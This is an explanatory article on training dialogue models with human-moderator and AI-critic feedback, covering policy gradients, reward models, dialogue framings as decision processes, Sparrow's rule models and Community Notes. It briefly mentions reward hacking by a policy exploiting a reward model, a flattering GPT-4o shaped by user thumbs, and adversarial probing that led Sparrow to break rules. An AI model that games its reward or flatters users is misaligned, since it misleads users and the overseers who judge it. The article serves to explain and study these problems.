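# Human moderator and AI critic feedback as reward for training dialogue models by reinforcement learning

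## What does it mean to use someone's feedback as a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Roughly, a chatbot writes a reply, someone judges it, a program turns the judgement into a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make replies with high numbers more likely. If the judge is a second language model, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

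Developers use this method for qualities that people can recognise more easily than they can define. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful answer to a confused customer. Developers could instead pay people to write good answers and train the model to imitate them, but writing answers takes longer than judging them, and imitation gives the model no examples of what to avoid.

### Policy, reward, return and advantage

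A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action given the current state. In a dialogue, the state is the text so far, and the action can be a single token or a whole reply. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers used to compute them.

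The reward is the number that the learning algorithm receives for an action or for a whole episode, an episode being the stretch of behaviour over which rewards add up. Since an early action can affect later rewards, the algorithm works with the return, the sum of present and later rewards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If four replies earn 0, 0, 0 and 1, the return from the first reply is 0.729 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1 with $\gamma = 1$. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF for language models usually uses $\gamma = 1$, because the judgement applies to the whole reply, not its individual tokens.

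A return means little in isolation. A return of 0.7 is good news if the policy usually gets 0.5 from that point, and bad news if it usually gets 0.9. The advantage captures this: it is the return that follows an action minus the return that the policy gets on average from the same state. The central formula of the field, the policy gradient, uses the advantage as a weight:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

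$J(\theta)$ is the expected return of a policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $A_t$ is the advantage of that action. The sum runs over the steps of an episode, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over episodes that the policy itself produces. Following this gradient raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, with a stronger push the further the advantage is from zero.

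### Why a judgement can train a model without a derivative

Neural networks usually learn by differentiation. A program computes an error and calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect it. A moderator's opinion does not fit this method, because she reads a conversation and clicks a button, and no formula connects her click to the parameters of the model that wrote the text.

The policy gradient does not need one. Write the expected reward as a sum over all the replies $y$ that the policy might give, each with its probability and its reward:

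$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, R(y)$$

The parameters appear only in $\pi_\theta(y)$. Changing them alters how often the policy writes a given text, but the evaluator's score for that text, $R(y)$, stays fixed. The gradient therefore requires only the derivatives of the probabilities, which the model computes and a program can differentiate, with each derivative multiplied by the reward. Because $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the sum over all possible replies becomes an average over replies that the policy writes, which a developer can estimate from a sample.

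A toy calculation shows this at work. Suppose a policy knows only two replies, a correct one with probability 0.6 and a wrong one with probability 0.4, and an evaluator gives them 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.6, so the correct reply has an advantage of 0.4 and the wrong one an advantage of −0.6. Let a single parameter set the log-odds of the correct reply. The derivative of the log-probability is then 0.4 for the correct reply and −0.6 for the wrong one, and the policy gradient comes to

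$$0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times (-0.6) \times (-0.6) = 0.24$$

Differentiating the expected reward directly gives the same 0.24. The calculation used only the evaluator's two numbers, so it would be the same whether a person, a language model or a coin flip had produced them. This is convenient, but it also causes much of the trouble with the method.

A numerical reward measures how good a reply was but doesn't show which change would have improved it, and the policy can learn only from replies it writes. Estimates from small samples are also noisy, and Lambert points out that the noise gets worse when rewards are sparse. Subtracting the average reward, as the advantage does, reduces the noise without changing the expected direction of the update.

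### From verdicts to a reward model to a policy

In principle, a person could score every reply during training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, rejected direct scoring because it would take far too much human effort. Systems at the time needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. They instead trained a second network, now called a reward model, to predict human judgments, and used its predictions as the reward for training the policy.

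Their experiments used Atari games and simulated robots, not language. Contractors watched pairs of clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose the better clip. The researchers fitted the reward model to these choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, while the policy trained alongside. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. On Atari, with 5,500 comparisons, the method did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on some games and worse on others. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a task for which no one had a reward formula, from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour. Altogether, people judged under 1% of what the systems did.

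OpenAI carried the idea over to a general-purpose language model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that a team of about 40 contractors helped to train. The contractors first wrote model answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This produced the starting model. What followed became the standard pipeline, in three stages:

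1. Collect verdicts. For each prompt, labellers ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst.
2. Fit a reward model. A network with 6 billion parameters learned from the rankings, on 33,000 prompts, to give a single number to any prompt and reply.
3. Optimise the policy. On 31,000 prompts the policy wrote replies, the reward model scored them, and a policy-gradient algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can go, adjusted the policy.

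No person judged anything in the third stage. The policy met human opinion only through the reward model, and the reward model had learned mostly from replies by earlier versions of the policy. Its scores for unfamiliar kinds of text deserve less trust, and a policy under pressure to score highly may well find such text (reward hacking). Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a charge for moving away from the starting model. Leaving aside a further term that preserved the model's general language skills, the policy was to maximise

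$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r_\phi(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a reply that the policy writes to it, $r_\phi$ the reward model's score, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, hence the name KL penalty. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to give a certain reply, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the reply loses 0.23 of its score. It must be good enough to pay for that. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to where it began and a small one lets it chase the score.

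Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. People who had supplied none of the training data showed similar preferences, so the policy had not merely learned the tastes of its own labellers. But the training optimised for labellers' preferences, so these figures show that it produces replies labellers approve of when they read them, not whether those replies are what users need.

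Human preference is now one of several sources of reward. *RubricHub* (2026) also lists outcomes that a program can check, such as whether code passes unit tests, and rubrics for open-ended tasks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that, under a rubric, a language model judges a reply on each criterion, and the results are combined into one number. The KL penalty has become optional. Lambert reports that many training set-ups for reasoning models omit it, and the rubric experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) ran without it.

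### Two things called a critic

The literature uses the word "critic" for two different models, and confusing them can cause serious problems for anyone building a system with AI feedback.

In the older usage, a critic is a network that predicts how much reward is still to come from a given point. A plainer term for it is "value model". Algorithms that use one are called "actor-critic", where the actor is the policy. To compute an advantage, PPO takes the return that actually followed a state and subtracts the average return that the value model predicts for that state.

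An AI critic is a language model that judges or criticises the policy's output. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is a well-known early example. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) summarises it as a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of written principles, and the criticisms serve as a training signal.

Suppose a value model and an AI critic both output 0.7 in the middle of a conversation. The value model's 0.7 is a forecast that the policy tends to collect about 0.7 more reward from that point on. This forecast is based on the policy's own past returns and has to change whenever the policy does. The AI critic's 0.7 is a score for the reply just given, and if that score is wrong, it teaches the policy the wrong thing. A poor forecast from the value model makes the updates noisier but doesn't change their expected direction,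 as long as the forecast is used only as the average to subtract. Some algorithms also use the forecasts in place of rewards that have not yet come in, and then forecast errors do distort the update.

Reinforcement learning can also work without a value model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), popular for training reasoning models, samples several replies to the same prompt and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. Training still requires an evaluator, whether a person, a model or a program, to supply the rewards.

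### An invented example: the help forum

In this invented example, a software company runs a help forum where an assistant built on a language model holds 1,000 conversations a week. Each conversation has four turns, or assistant replies, for a total of 4,000. An AI critic scores every reply from 0 to 1. A human moderator reads 50 of the conversations, gives each a single verdict at its end, and submits all 50 verdicts together when the week is over. The company wants to train the assistant on both the scores and the verdicts.

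The moderator's feedback is sparse. She leaves 950 conversations unread, which contain 3,800 replies. The reward for those replies is unobserved, which is different from a reward of zero because some of those conversations may have been the best of the week.

The feedback is also delayed. The verdict comes after the fourth reply and covers the whole conversation. If the second reply told the user to delete the wrong folder and the other three were sound, a low verdict does not show which reply was at fault.

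The feedback is also periodic. If the company has kept training the assistant during the week, for instance on the AI critic's scores, the 50 verdicts will be about replies from an earlier version of the policy by the time they arrive.

The AI critic avoids all three difficulties because it scores every reply as soon as the assistant writes it. It supplies 80 scores for each of the moderator's verdicts. Training on those scores alone would be risky, because they may not agree with the moderator's judgement, and the company can check this only by comparing them with the 50 verdicts.

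## What are the state, the action and the episode in a dialogue?

Before feedback from a human moderator or AI critic can train a policy, a developer has to divide the conversation into states, actions and episodes. There are several ways to do this, and the choice determines which consequences of a reply count for or against it.

All of them build on the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a discount factor, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after a given state and action. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the process's history that helps to predict the next state. An episode starts in an initial state and ends in a terminal one.

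In one conversation from the invented help forum, a user writes that the program crashes when it opens ($u_1$). The assistant asks which version the user has ($a_1$). The user answers that it is version 5 ($u_2$), and the assistant explains how to reset a settings file that version 5 cannot read ($a_2$). The AI critic scores these two replies 0.5 and 0.8. Two more turns follow, and after the fourth turn the moderator gives the whole conversation 0.9.

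### One reply as a single action

In the simplest framing, the state is the text so far, the action is a complete reply, and the episode ends when that reply receives its reward. No later state follows, so there are no transitions to model. Researchers call this a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The learner sees a context and takes one action for one reward, much as a gambler pulls a lever for a payout. InstructGPT's training works this way, with one prompt, one reply and one score from the reward model per episode.

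The forum conversation becomes two unconnected episodes:

- state $u_1$, action $a_1$, reward 0.5
- state $(u_1, a_1, u_2)$, action $a_2$, reward 0.8

The second state includes the earlier exchange, but the question that made the good answer possible gets no credit for the 0.8. Suppose that guessing at the cause straight away would have scored 0.7. Training would then make the guess more likely and the question less likely. According to *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024), a model that learns from single replies tends to try to settle the request at once, giving as much information as it can, while one that learns over several turns can ask a question first.

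The moderator's score of 0.9 doesn't fit here because it covers four replies together. A developer can use it by treating the entire conversation as one action. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, a toolkit for training language models on multi-turn tasks, describe two drawbacks of this approach. Every turn gets the same credit, and the discount factor is fixed at 1, so a conversation that solves the problem in two turns gets no more reward than one that takes ten.

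### Each token as an action

An MDP can also treat each token as an action. The state is then the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the transition appends the next token to the text. *From r to Q* (2024) defines this token-level MDP formally. Within a reply, the transition is deterministic because the same state and token always produce the same next state.

In the example, the policy starts from $u_1$ and chooses "Which". The next state is $u_1$ followed by "Which", and the policy chooses "version". The policy continues until it chooses a marker that ends the reply. It receives the reward of 0.5 for that marker and zero for every earlier token.

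For a single reply, this looks like a richer problem than the bandit, but it often comes to the same thing. The probability of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. If the only reward $R$ comes at the end and $\gamma = 1$, every token has the same return, and

$$\sum_t R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

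where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. The right-hand side is the bandit's gradient. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) argues on these grounds that RLHF is really a bandit problem in the notation of an MDP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that the learner has no need to explore how one state leads to another, since inside a reply there is nothing to discover.

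The token-level view is useful when the training signal differs between tokens. Lambert gives two common cases, a value model that makes a new prediction at each token and a KL penalty applied at each token. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) replaces the single score for the reply with a reward for each token.

In a conversation, transitions are deterministic only within a reply. After $a_1$, the next state includes the user's whole second message, which the policy didn't write and couldn't predict with certainty. Training programs mask the user's tokens, leaving them out of the update, so that the assistant doesn't learn to write the user's half of the conversation. Masking doesn't help the value model, though. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Turn-PPO* that the value model's forecasts suffer because it has to make them across two very different kinds of step, the addition of one token and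 the arrival of a whole message.

Discounting per token also makes a reward at the end of a long dialogue very small for the early tokens. If four replies contain 250 tokens each and $\gamma$ is 0.99 per token, the final reward is multiplied by $0.99^{999}$, or about 0.00004, for the first token. With the same $\gamma$ per turn, the first reply still gets 97% of the reward. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on a model for software tasks, gives this vanishing signal as one reason to discount over larger units than tokens.

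### Each turn as an action

The turn-level framing keeps whole replies as actions but joins them into one episode. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, define the state as the full history up to the policy's next reply:

$$s_t = (x_1, a_1, x_2, a_2, \dots, x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is whatever arrives before reply $a_t$, normally the user's message, and $P$, which is unknown, gives the probabilities of what the user will write next. The user has the same role as the rules in chess, except that the user is unpredictable.

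The example is now a single episode. It starts in $s_1 = u_1$, where the question $a_1$ earns 0.5. The user's answer produces $s_2 = (u_1, a_1, u_2)$, where the reply $a_2$ earns 0.8. The moderator's verdict can be attached to the fourth turn, which ends the episode. Without that verdict, $a_1$ and $a_2$ earn a total of 1.3 with $\gamma = 1$. If the guess had earned 0.7, the user had reported that it failed, and the next reply had earned 0.4, the total would have been 1.1. The question therefore has the higher total, although it lost to the guess in the bandit framing.

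A turn-level discount can also favor shorter dialogues. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to find a hidden number between 1 and 50, telling it "higher" or "lower" after each guess. Halving the range each time takes about 5.6 guesses, and the model came close to that only with a discount factor below 1. On the forum, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 for solving the problem has a discounted value at the start of 0.9 if it comes at the second turn and about 0.73 if it comes at the fourth.

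The policy cannot produce an episode alone, because an episode also includes the user's replies. A method like GRPO compares several replies to the same prompt, and in a conversation the worth of each reply depends on how the user would have responded to it. Trying eight replies at each of four turns would take $8^4 = 4{,}096$ conversations from one opening message, but a real user supplies only one. Simulated users can supply the others, but Jiang and colleagues consider them hard to build and validate, and instead fit a turn-level forecast to batches of logged conversations.

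### Turns above, tokens below

Zhou and colleagues combine the two levels in ArCHer, short for "Actor-Critic Framework with a Hierarchical Structure". The upper level is the turn-level MDP, and each of its actions contains a token-level MDP that lasts for one reply.

Value models work on the upper level. One estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after giving reply $a$ in state $s$, and another estimates $V(s)$, the return to expect from $s$ before the policy has chosen a reply. The program trains them to agree with each other and with the rewards:

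$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma V(s'), \qquad A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state after the user has answered. The advantage $A(s,a)$ then takes the place of the reward model's score on the lower level. Suppose that the moderator's verdict is the only reward, and that the estimates are $V(u_1) = 0.60$ and $Q(u_1, a_1) = 0.72$. Asking for the version has an advantage of 0.12, and the token-level policy gradient uses 0.12 as the reward at the end of that reply. If $V(s_2) = 0.75$ and $Q(s_2, a_2) = 0.85$, the explanation of the settings file gets 0.10.

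Only the upper level needs a user, because on the lower level the policy can write any number of candidate replies and the value models score them. The upper level can also learn from old conversations, which PPO discards after each round. But errors in the value models' forecasts now affect what the policy learns.

Zhou and colleagues tested ArCHer with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on text games and a simulated online shop. In Twenty Questions, the policy had to identify a hidden word, one of 157 possibilities, by asking yes-or-no questions, which another small model answered. PPO with token-level actions needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average return just above −17. ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000, hence the paper's claim of a hundredfold gain in efficiency. That return is still low, since the policy loses a point for every step without the right word and scores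 −20 if it never finds it.

The comparison also mixes the effects of the two-level framing and the reuse of old data. In another of the games, learning became unstable when ArCHer trained on only the latest 48 episodes, so the stored data clearly mattered. A theoretical result in the paper better isolates the effect of the framing. In the worst case, the bound on the error in the advantages is $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times as large for a token-level value model as for a turn-level one, where $L$ is the greatest number of tokens in a reply. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $L = 64$, the factor is 7.6. These are only bounds, and the actual errors may differ by much less.

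*VAGEN* (2025) adapts the scheme to train models that act on images as well as text. It first computes an advantage for each turn, then uses it as the starting point for the advantages of the tokens in that turn.

### Does the turn-level framing help?

Li and colleagues published the most direct comparison in December 2025. They trained open-weight Qwen models with two versions of PPO, one that treats each token as an action and one, turn-PPO, that treats each turn as an action. They also ran GRPO, giving every token in an episode the same advantage. WebShop is a simulated shopping site where the model has to find and buy a product that fits a description. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the model pushes boxes onto targets, and a wrong push can be impossible to undo. The figures are average rewards, and "crash" means training collapsed.

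| Task | Model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-level PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning | crash | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | crash | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | crash | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Turn-level PPO scored highest in all five rows. On WebShop it beat token-level PPO by only 0.01 to 0.03, which could be luck, since there are no error bars. The Sokoban gains are more convincing, but turn-level PPO changes more than the definition of an action. It also limits updates by the whole reply instead of by the token, which may explain part of its stability. The largest contrast in the table is between GRPO's three crashes and the PPO runs that didn't crash, including the token-level ones, so having a value model seems to have mattered more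 than the size of the action.

Liu and colleagues also treated turns as actions in PPO, with mixed results. Their PPO did best on Sudoku but poorly on Minesweeper, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning a good value model. A plain policy gradient over turns, with returns rescaled across the batch and no value model, matched or beat both PPO and GRPO in all eight environments. GRPO did reasonably well on the three single-turn tasks but fell behind on games that gave a reward at every turn.

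None of these tasks involves a person responding to the model. A shopping site returns the same page for the same click, whereas two users may answer the same question differently. This variation should make turn-level forecasts more valuable but also harder to learn, and the experiments do not show which effect is larger.

Token-level training is enough when the evaluator judges a reply without regard to what follows, as with a summary, the answer to a mathematical problem, and some conversations. No outside text interrupts such a reply, and its single reward comes at the end. But if the assistant searches the company's manual halfway through a reply, the search result is an unpredictable transition inside it. *Let It Flow* therefore divides the episodes of tool-using models into "chunks" that run from one outside interaction to the next.

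### What the history leaves out

The turn-level state contains everything the user and the assistant have written, but not what the user wants, how much the user understands, or whether a terse "fine" means the user is satisfied or has given up. When these hidden facts affect what happens next, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the policy receives observations that reveal only part of the true state. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a text game in which the player types "go south" and reads that there is a garden ahead, while the full map stays hidden.

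Using the full history as the state formally makes the problem an MDP again, because the state leaves out no earlier part of the dialogue that could improve the prediction, but the user's needs remain uncertain. Two users who type the same words share a state even if they need opposite things, so the policy has to give both the same reply or draw their replies from the same probabilities.

This is why asking a question first can increase the expected return. Suppose that 70% of the users who write $u_1$ have version 5, and that users leave if the first fix fails. Offering the fix for version 5 immediately solves the problem 70% of the time, so the expected return is 0.7. Asking which version they have first solves it for everyone one turn later, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the expected return is 0.9.

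Cao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *ATPO*, built a medical version of this problem on an ArCHer-style, two-level MDP. A language model plays a patient and holds a list of facts about the case. The policy sees only part of the case at first and can question the patient before picking a diagnosis or other answer from a list. The simulated patient keeps to its facts, inventing something only 1.2% of the time in the researchers' check. Real patients forget, misunderstand questions and leave out what embarrasses them, so hidden facts are harder to draw out in a real consultation.

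Some important outcomes occur after the episode ends. The reset settings file may work today and fail next week, or the user may cancel the subscription a month later. These events can affect the policy only if the company records them and counts them in the reward.

### Dialogue managers before language models

Researchers treated dialogue as a decision process long before language models could hold a conversation. In telephone systems of the 1990s, a component called the dialogue manager chose the next move, such as asking for a date or confirming a city, from a short list. Other components turned speech into text and moves into sentences. Reinforcement learning was practical because there were so few states and actions.

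Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000), in *A Stochastic Model of Human-Machine Interaction for Learning Dialog Strategies*, described a dialogue system as a Markov decision process (MDP). They fitted a simulated user to data and used it to train a dialogue manager for air travel enquiries. The manager learned a strategy similar to ones that experts had designed by hand. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, used dialogues with people instead. They trained a telephone system that recommended things to do in New Jersey, and after 311 training dialogues its task completion rate rose from 52% to 64%.

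Speech recognition made many mistakes, so a dialogue manager could not rely even on the transcript of the user's words. *POMDP-Based Statistical Spoken Dialog Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reviewed systems that represented this uncertainty explicitly. They kept a "belief state", a probability for each goal the user might have, and updated it after every utterance. A language model has no such explicit list and must infer the user's goal from the dialogue history each time it replies.

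With neural networks, actions changed from choices on a short list to free text. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) had two copies of a model talk to each other. Each action was a whole utterance, and the state was only the previous two turns. Formulas for qualities such as coherence and ease of answering determined the reward, without any human judgment of the dialogue.

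### A moderator's message as text or as a number

A moderator on the forum may also write a note, such as "ask for the version before you suggest a fix". The developer can add the note to the state as input text for the policy, turn it into a reward, or do both. Jiang and colleagues' definition allows the note to be included as text, because $x_t$ can hold more than the user's message.

Adding a moderator's note to the state as text tells the policy what was wrong and can improve the very next reply, but reading the note does not change the policy's parameters. If training then rewards that next reply, the policy learns to act on notes, which is useful only where there will be notes. Converting the note into a low reward, say 0.2, for the reply that skipped the question makes that reply less likely in future, whether or not a moderator is present, but leaves out the explanation.

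In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this difference on puzzles, mathematics and creative writing. The policy made an attempt, read a critique and tried again, and ordinary multi-turn training rewarded both attempts. The second attempts improved but the first ones hardly did, so the policy had learned to use a critique but not to do much better without one.

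The first remedy treats a good second attempt as a demonstration. The program trains the policy to give the answer it wrote after seeing the critique as a reply to the original prompt. The weight is the reward of the second attempt minus the average reward of the first attempts. Comparing second attempts only with each other would fail when the critiques work well. If eight second attempts each have a 95% chance of success, all eight succeed in 66% of cases, and the policy then learns nothing because every advantage is zero. The second remedy trains the policy to predict the critique, using tokens that the program would normally mask. Both remedies beat standard single-turn GRPO in the reported tests.

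On the forum, the moderator's note arrives too late to affect the next reply. The company could still replay a conversation with the note attached and train on the corrected reply, as Song and colleagues do. This works only for conversations the moderator has read.

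## How does a moderator's judgement become a number?

To use a moderator's judgement as a reward, someone has to convert it into a number. The conversion depends on whether the moderator rated a conversation, chose between two replies, flagged a broken rule or rewrote a sentence, and it always requires an assumption about what the moderator meant.

### Ratings, thumbs, removals and edits

A rating is already a number, but people use scales differently. If one moderator on the help forum gives 2 out of 5 on average and another gives 4, a 3 is a good rating from the first and a poor one from the second. Subtracting each moderator's average turns these ratings into +1 and −1. This works only if both moderators read equally good conversations. If the company sends its hardest cases to the strict moderator, the correction hides a real difference in quality.

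A thumbs up or down can become +1 or −1, but silence is harder to convert. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that counted approval as 0.5, disapproval as −0.5 and no response as 0. But the meaning of silence varies, because some people reward good actions and ignore bad ones, while others mostly punish. In one experiment, researchers changed what silence meant by changing the instructions. If the forum's moderator clicks only when something is wrong, her silence is mild approval of a conversation she has read, but an unobserved reward for one she hasn't, so the company needs to log which conversations she opened. Thumbs from users are easier to collect but riskier, and they contributed to an overly flattering version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025.

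A removal works like a thumbs down with a high threshold. The removed reply can get a reward of −1, but removals do not distinguish between the replies that stay up, which range from excellent to barely tolerable.

Edits carry more information. Suppose the moderator changes "delete the settings folder" to "rename the settings folder". The company can train the policy to imitate the corrected reply, or record that the corrected reply is better than the original. The number of changed words would be a poor penalty, because this one-word edit may save a user's data while a thirty-word edit may only soften the tone.

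### From a choice to a score

Choices between two replies avoid the problem of personal scales, since a strict moderator and a lenient one can both pick the better reply. The Bradley-Terry model, which Christiano and colleagues used for their video clips, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each reply has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of choosing reply A over reply B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

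Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives the second. The usual symbol for this S-shaped function is $\sigma$. Equal scores give a 50% chance. A difference of 1 gives $1/(1 + 0.37)$, or 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

To fit a reward model, a developer looks for the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

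$$L(\phi) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the reply the evaluator chose for prompt $x$, $y_l$ is the one she rejected, and $\phi$ denotes the reward model's parameters.

Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. If a moderator chooses A, the loss is 0.31 and its slope pushes the difference up with strength 0.27. If she chooses B, the loss is 1.31 and the slope pushes the difference down with strength 0.73. When 73 of every 100 choices favour A, the pushes cancel, because 73 × 0.27 equals 27 × 0.73, and the difference stays at 1. The difference therefore measures how consistently moderators prefer A, not how much better A is. A small but obvious improvement, such as fixing a spelling mistake, can produce a larger difference than fixing a serious error that half the moderators overlook.

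The loss contains only differences between scores, so scores of 2 and 1 fit the data as well as 102 and 101, or −4 and −5. In general, if comparisons link all the items, they determine the scores only up to an added constant (Xing, 2026, *Attention Limited Reward Learning*). Since moderators compare replies to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant. A score of zero is therefore not neutral, and a reply that scores 3 on one prompt need not be better than a reply that scores 1 on another.

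Adding a constant to every score does no harm when training compares replies to the same prompt, because the constant cancels, but it can do a lot of harm in a conversation of several turns. Adding 1 to the score of every turn leaves the fit to the moderators' choices unchanged, but with $\gamma = 1$ it adds 6 to the return of a six-turn conversation and only 4 to that of a four-turn one. This rewards the policy for prolonging conversations, while subtracting 1 from every turn rewards it for ending them early.

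Each comparison also takes time, so the choice of pairs matters. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated judgements of 100 items with known values. Bradley-Terry with random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to beat a method that used fewer than 2,500 on average. The more efficient method repeatedly paired items when it was hard to predict which would win. But it needs the results of one round to plan the next, so it does not suit a moderator who submits all her verdicts at the end of the week.

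### Flags for broken rules: Sparrow

When a moderator picks the better of two replies, the choice doesn't show whether either is acceptable. Both might reveal another customer's address. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, presented in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022), was an early attempt to train on both choices and flags for broken rules.

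Sparrow answered factual questions and could quote search results as evidence. The researchers built it on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and wrote 23 short rules for it that forbade threats, financial advice and claims to have feelings, among other things. In one task, raters picked the best of several replies. In another, called adversarial probing, each rater received one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then reported whether it did.

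The choices trained a Bradley-Terry preference model. Raters could also mark all the replies in a comparison as poor, and training pushed the scores of those replies below zero, which gave the zero point some meaning. The flags trained a separate rule model, which took a dialogue and the text of one rule and estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken that rule. Checking one rule at a time helped the model detect dialogues with any violation. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.77 for a general classifier trained on the same data.

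For reinforcement learning, the researchers averaged the scores for all the rules and added the result to the preference score. They first rescaled both by their running mean and standard deviation because the two models' outputs had different ranges. They also added programmed rewards for valid and concise replies. Because the scores are added together, a high preference score can offset a rule violation. With 23 rules, a reply that is certain to break one rule lowers the average by only 1/23, or about 0.04, before rescaling.

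When in use, Sparrow also wrote eight candidate replies and showed the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{e^{R_{\text{pref}}}}{e^{R_{\text{pref}}} + e^{\bar{R}_{\text{pref}}}} \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

where $R_{\text{pref}}$ is the preference score, $\bar{R}_{\text{pref}}$ is its average, and $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule $i$. Multiplication is stricter than averaging. If one of 23 probabilities is 0.01 and the rest are 1, the second factor falls to 0.82, while the ordinary average would be 0.96.

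Raters who tried to make this version of Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Raters also preferred its answers to those of versions that were only prompted. Training only on preferences made the replies more popular, but they broke more rules, so the flags for broken rules added information that the preferences lacked.

Training helped with some rules but not with those on stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. To protect the raters' well-being, Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules. They also suspected that many raters in the preference task, who had never worked with the rules, were choosing replies that broke them.

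In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues attribute some reward hacking to human judgements that lack explicit criteria. They propose a method that combines the range of human preferences with the precision of rule-based checks.

### Ratings from a crowd: Community Notes

Many moderation systems now rely on volunteers. On the social media platform X, contributors to Community Notes write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Its algorithm fits the ratings with the model

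$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

where $r_{un}$ is user $u$'s rating of note $n$, $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is the user's own leniency. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ represent the user's viewpoint and the note's slant, and their product is large when the two match. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness score.

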